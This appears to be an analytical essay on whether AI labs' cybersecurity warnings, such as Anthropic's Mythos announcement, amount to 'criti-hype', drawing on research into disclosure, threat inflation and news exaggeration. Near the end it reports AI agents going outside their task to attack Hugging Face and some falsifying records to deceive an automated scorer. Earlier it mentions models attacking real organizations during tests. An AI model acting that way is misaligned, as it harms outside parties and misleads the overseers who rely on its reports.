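Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and presents them as dangers. Like ordinary hype, it is used to seek money, but for preventing a terrible future rather than delivering a wonderful one. One of his examples is a headline warning that hacked sex robots could murder people. Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* applied the idea to a company's warning about its own product.

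A lab's warning can work as advertising even when it is sincere, because different readers draw different conclusions from it. If a lab announces that its model finds software flaws most experts would miss, programmers learn that the model is good at reading code, and investors learn that the lab may be ahead of its rivals. Security chiefs learn that attackers could soon have a similar tool, and that the lab sells one for defence. Restricting access may add to the effect, since people tend to want what only a few can have.

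Jones (2025) made a similar point about the espionage report in her Semafor article *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*. She wrote that the attackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek highlighted Anthropic's lead.

Criti-hype explains why a company might benefit from a false warning, but it doesn't help readers recognize one, because a true warning would advertise a powerful model just as well. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted in Fierce Network, guessed that Mythos was just an unfinished product on trial with a few partners. He predicted that Anthropic would declare it safe and offer it to anyone just before it next needed to raise money. Six months later, Anthropic was still vetting people who wanted its models' less restricted hacking abilities, and AISI had found Mythos better at attacking networks than earlier models. Windsor was more accurate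 in expecting AI to do "something really stupid" rather than wipe out humanity. Anthropic later found that its models had attacked real organizations during badly configured tests.

### Whether bad news is good marketing

Jones thought that Anthropic's disclosures had strengthened its reputation for openness, but she also cited Texas researchers who reported in the *Academy of Marketing Studies Journal* that scandals harm a company's image and make people less likely to buy from it. Another article she cited, by Australian academics, found that volunteering bad news can make a brand look transparent, depending on its existing reputation and how it shares the news. The Australians warned that "repetitive or vague disclosures" may provoke scepticism, and Jones noted that some people had already criticized the espionage report as vague.

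Researchers on crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organization reveals its own bad news before someone else does. Their experiments suggest that it can help, under certain conditions:

- In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.
- In *Softening the blow* (2014), it considerably reduced the damage for some companies but made no difference for those with a good reputation.
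- In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, it helped when the company had done something morally wrong, but not when its product had caused harm.

A model that breaks into a stranger's server could fall under either heading in the last study, as a faulty product or as the result of a company's carelessness.

The last two studies compared a company that confesses with one that somebody else exposes. This comparison fits the Medicare breach, which the Australian government announced before OpenAI did, but not the espionage campaign, which the public might never have heard about if Anthropic had kept quiet. To find out whether Anthropic gained from speaking, researchers would need to compare disclosure with silence.

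Staying silent may sometimes be better for a lab's business. Verdict describes 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 people, in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. Schilke's explanation was that the penalty for what someone reveals may outweigh the credit for revealing it. The same could apply to a lab reporting an attack, though that is very different from admitting to using a chatbot.

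All this research concerns embarrassing news, whereas a finding about a model's capabilities also makes the product look good. A lab therefore has more reason to publicize such a finding than its own mistakes. That fits OpenAI's behavior, since it was quick to make its announcement about Astra but slow to warn about the Medicare breach. The two cases differed in other ways, though, so they don't prove that marketing was the reason. Jones's own judgement came the day after the espionage report, too early to know how the report would affect Anthropic's reputation.

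### Public concern for present harms

The claim about public concern has been the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, having registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

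Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each risk, how likely the risk was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating. Participants generally considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

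One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for running many tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.45). The 95% confidence interval calculated from those two numbers is about −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall was probably very small. This null result is far more informative than the one from the 2025 laboratory trial, whose interval included a doubling.

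The "do not distract" in the paper's title is firmer than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi wrote more accurately that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. Their participants also saw a few headlines once, while the public may see such stories for months, and the headlines were about extinction rather than hacking. Within those limits, the study is good evidence against the claim that alarming stories make people care less about present harms.

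The study does not test what happens to budgets or legislation. Its main results are separate ratings, so a participant can rate two risks as serious without choosing between them. Security managers and parliamentary committees do have to choose, because their time is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the study as evidence about individuals that leaves open how institutions set agendas, allocate funding and direct regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

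### Defenders' time and money

After the espionage report, the security professional Daniel Card complained that most organizations can't stop people choosing bad passwords or patch the servers they know about. He wrote, as quoted by The Stack, that attackers still beat these organizations with simple scripts. Such an organization would waste its time if it spent a week preparing for autonomous AI spies. Forrester agrees that the security industry pays too much attention to novel attacks and unknown flaws, which attackers rarely need.

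But Forrester also advises security chiefs to use labs' disclosures as "ammo" to win larger budgets and protect jobs. If boards agree, an alarming report adds to security budgets rather than diverting existing funds. Some of the new money might go to unnecessary AI products, but some could pay for the patching that Card wants.

The advice that followed the Mythos announcement was mostly about the basics. Roy Chua, of the research firm AvidThink, told Fierce Network that telecom companies should urgently adopt practices such as keeping an inventory of their software components and scanning new code for flaws before adding it to their products. Another analyst, Jack Gold, said telecom companies should not seek direct access to Mythos and that flaws in old code were neither surprising nor necessarily easy to exploit. Several later incidents also point to ordinary weaknesses, since Gemini got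 into companies' systems with guessed and leaked passwords. However, the advice does not show what companies actually spent.

The best evidence of lost time comes from the overloaded open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's bug reports. Most of the reviewed bugs were real, so the main cause was the volume of accurate findings, not hype. But overstated severity could have made the problem worse. Based on the reviews up to May, a maintainer who dropped other work for every flaw Mythos rated high or critical would have done so unnecessarily about three times in eight.

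Fear can also discourage people from acting. *Does Fear Work?*, from the insurance broker GrECo, describes a study by Lawson and colleagues of Twitter messages about *American Blackout*, a 2013 television film about a cyberattack that cuts off power across the United States. Some viewers felt a greater urgency about security, but many expressed fatalism and helplessness. The messages came from people who chose to comment on a disaster film, and they don't show what those people did later. A security team may react differently from a television audience.

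It is plausible that hype draws attention away from other risks in teams that are already overstretched, but this evidence doesn't establish it. Researchers could test the claim by following the same organizations through a major announcement such as Mythos and recording how quickly they patched known flaws and how many staff accounts required a second login step. If patching slowed only in organizations that started large AI security projects, the claim would have solid support.

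### Lawmakers and the literature on threat inflation

Security specialists were arguing about exaggerated threats long before large language models. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Brito and Watkins compared American warnings about cyberattacks with the case for invading Iraq in 2003. They took the term "threat inflation" from political science, where it refers to elites exaggerating threats.

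Their account of Iraq shows how weak evidence can seem to gain independent support. Anonymous officials told *The New York Times* that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television, so the government appeared to have outside confirmation of its claim. Officials also grouped chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together, which let them combine the likelihood of the less destructive weapons with the destructive power of nuclear ones.

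Both problems can arise with findings about AI. The congressional hearing on the espionage campaign could look like independent confirmation of Anthropic's report, but the committee had cited that same report. A large total of "vulnerabilities" can make many minor flaws seem as serious as the few critical ones counted with them.

Brito and Watkins found the same weaknesses in a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission said that America was losing a battle in cyberspace and recommended that the government regulate it. Part of its evidence was that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared probing to trying doorknobs to see if they are unlocked, which doesn't show that anyone broke in or did any damage. They feared that a "cyber-industrial complex"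 of contractors would create demand for the protection it sold.

Jeremy Epstein replied in Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* that a person whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. He accepted that contractors were chasing money and that excessive secrecy made the threat hard to assess. But he said researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived, and that a problem can be real even if someone profits from it. He also argued that governments could not wait for full quantitative proof, any more than they could demand an exact count of foreign spies before funding the CIA.

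Epstein is right about profit, and he answers the crude version of the regulatory-capture charge against Anthropic. His appeal to experts is weaker when the experts who hold the evidence work for the company making the claim. Outsiders then need some way to check the claim, even if full proof has to come later.

Lawson, a communication scholar, studied the effect of what he called "cyber-doom" scenarios, in which an attack brings down power, banking and transport together. He argued that such stories were pushing American policy towards central and military control, citing the creation of a military Cyber Command and proposals for an internet "kill switch". He thought research instead supported repairing and modernizing systems and letting communities organize their own response.

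A later article, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, adds that some advocates chose frightening stories out of frustration that nobody listened to calmer ones. The supposed enemy also kept changing, from foreign spies in the 1980s to terrorists in the 1990s, then to hostile states, back to terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to Iraq in 2003. A law written to counter one of these enemies may be of little use against the next.

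But real attacks also pushed policy. The same article lists attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Google, which accused China in 2010. Lawmakers might have acted on these even without warnings of catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem for AI. Critics say that talk of catastrophe has increased investment and hype, but ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

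Two government actions in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether hype draws attention away from other risks. The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 may have been a response to an exaggerated threat, but Anthropic, the model's developer, argued that the threat was small. The October requirement to tell affected parties about incidents addressed a real gap, which alarming disclosures had helped reveal.

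The history of cybersecurity policy gives some support to the warning that hype could distract lawmakers from other risks, because officials have sometimes acted on threats that the public was not able to check. It doesn't show that AI security findings have displaced work on other harms. To show that, someone would have to identify a bill, inquiry or enforcement programme that stalled because officials had turned to an exaggerated finding.

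### How wording travels from a press release to the news

A lab can answer some complaints about hype by blaming journalists. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, tested a similar excuse in medicine. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, and compared them with the original research papers and 668 news stories. They counted an exaggeration when a release or story went further than the paper in any of three ways:

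| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about causes, from a study that found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people, from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

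The researchers also reported odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56 for the three types. In the last row, exaggeration was about nine times as common (86% against 10%), not 56 times. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, and at 86% an exaggerated story is about six times as likely as an accurate one.

Sumner and colleagues could not show that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, since a press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate a striking paper independently. But much other research shows that reporters rely heavily on releases, so the releases probably were a cause. Scientists usually approve the releases about their work, so they share responsibility for the exaggeration.

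Exaggeration did not bring a statistically significant increase in news coverage. Among releases with exaggerated advice, 59% got at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The other two types of exaggeration showed similar gaps of about seven percentage points. All three confidence intervals included zero, but they also included gains of more than 20 points, so these results don't rule out that exaggeration increases coverage.

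Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, then ran a randomized trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health-related releases before publication, and the researchers assigned each to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both kinds of suggestion, and a control group got only a trivial word change. The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions. The researchers examined 2,257 resulting news items.

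The researchers analysed the results in two ways. The first compares the groups as assigned, whether or not the press offices took the advice, which keeps the benefit of randomization. The second compares releases by their published wording, which is closer to what journalists saw but reintroduces the risk that careful releases differed in other ways.

| Outcome | As assigned: with suggestion / without | As published: with careful wording / without |
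|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| News stories that explained whether the study could show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The difference in headlines was statistically significant in both analyses, but the difference between 15% and 10% was not. The assigned groups ended up similar because many press offices were using careful wording before anyone suggested it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that overstated causal claims had become less common in releases after the 2014 study, though other changes may have contributed.

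The trial detected no loss of coverage from matching a press release's wording to the evidence. In the groups as assigned, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the trial had suggested such wording. The confidence interval included an odds ratio as low as 0.7, which would mean a fall from 55% to about 46%. Releases that explained what the study could show got more coverage than others (66% compared with 52%), but only in the analysis that ignored the random assignment. That difference may have arisen because press offices took more care over stories they already expected to do well.

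As with health news, few reporters covering AI can repeat the work they report on, so the company's wording matters a great deal. Anthropic's public post about the espionage campaign, for example, gave the wrong speed, and the error spread even among specialists.

AI labs' security announcements also differ from university press releases in important ways. A university press release describes a peer-reviewed paper, whereas a lab often writes both the announcement and the only technical account. Labs also brief reporters directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The health studies tested wording about causes and advice, not wording about the severity of a hacking threat.

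Caution is also easier for a leading AI lab than for a university, because a lab that announces a serious security finding can usually count on attention. Almost half the health releases got no coverage, so a university might worry that a dull headline would leave its research unreported. A lab that states the limits of its finding clearly might lose some dramatic headlines, but it is unlikely to be ignored. Reporters may still exaggerate a careful announcement. In Sumner's study, 10% to 18% of stories exaggerated even when the release had not, and reporters also exaggerated OpenAI's hedged announcement of GPT-2.

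### Whether people stop believing warnings

An earlier warning can make people doubt a later one. In his response to Mythos, the analyst Windsor listed GPT-2 and a later OpenAI model, o1, as systems that people had considered too dangerous to release, and noted that OpenAI had released them anyway and the world had not ended. That description of GPT-2 came from headlines, and seven years later he was using it as a reason to doubt a different company. When The Stack assessed the espionage report, it similarly recalled a mistaken claim that Anthropic's security chief had made in 2024.

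It can be reasonable for readers to discount later warnings if labs often warn about harmless models. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that labs always warn when one is. If labs also warn about 20% of harmless models, a warning raises the reader's estimate to 36%, because 10 of every 28 warnings would be justified. If they warn about 60% of harmless models, the same warning is much weaker evidence and raises the estimate only to 16%, because 10 of every 64 would be justified.

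Exaggerated warnings may leave some people believing a false claim while making others doubt true ones. According to Brito and Watkins, more than 40% of Americans surveyed in 2006 still believed that Saddam Hussein was personally involved in the 11 September attacks, years after President George W. Bush had said there was no evidence for it.

This claim has the clearest mechanism of the four and some direct examples, but the examples come from a few experts and commentators and don't show how much trust the public or security teams have lost. An experiment could measure this by showing people an early warning that later proves wrong, with or without a clear statement of its uncertainty, and then asking how they would respond to a new, well-supported warning. The result would also show whether a lab that admits its doubts keeps its credibility when it is wrong.

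### Understatement and mistaken scepticism

Playing down a risk also misdirects attention. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach left out the earlier warning signs, so early discussion focused on what the models could do, and little of it covered how the company had handled its alerts. OpenAI also said nothing about the Medicare breach, which gave Services Australia no reason to examine its portal.

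Sceptics can also mislead people by treating the limits of current models as lasting. *Humanity in the Age of AI* claimed in December 2025 that strategic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately works against its makers' wishes, had remained absent for 60 years. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents knowingly went outside their task to attack Hugging Face, and some falsified records to deceive an automated scorer. Those events make the claim of absence much harder to defend, although they don't establish a risk of human extinction and researchers can still dispute what to call the behaviour.

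*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* concluded after the espionage report that AI agents had "not yet been found to pose the dire threat" Anthropic described. Independent researchers had reported that agents could not carry out multi-step attacks without human help. Within a year, AISI's network tests and the token thefts in Anthropic's September 2026 report had made that view out of date. A security team that had waited because of it would have lost time.

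The sceptics were still right to ask for indicators of compromise and a clear account of what people had done.
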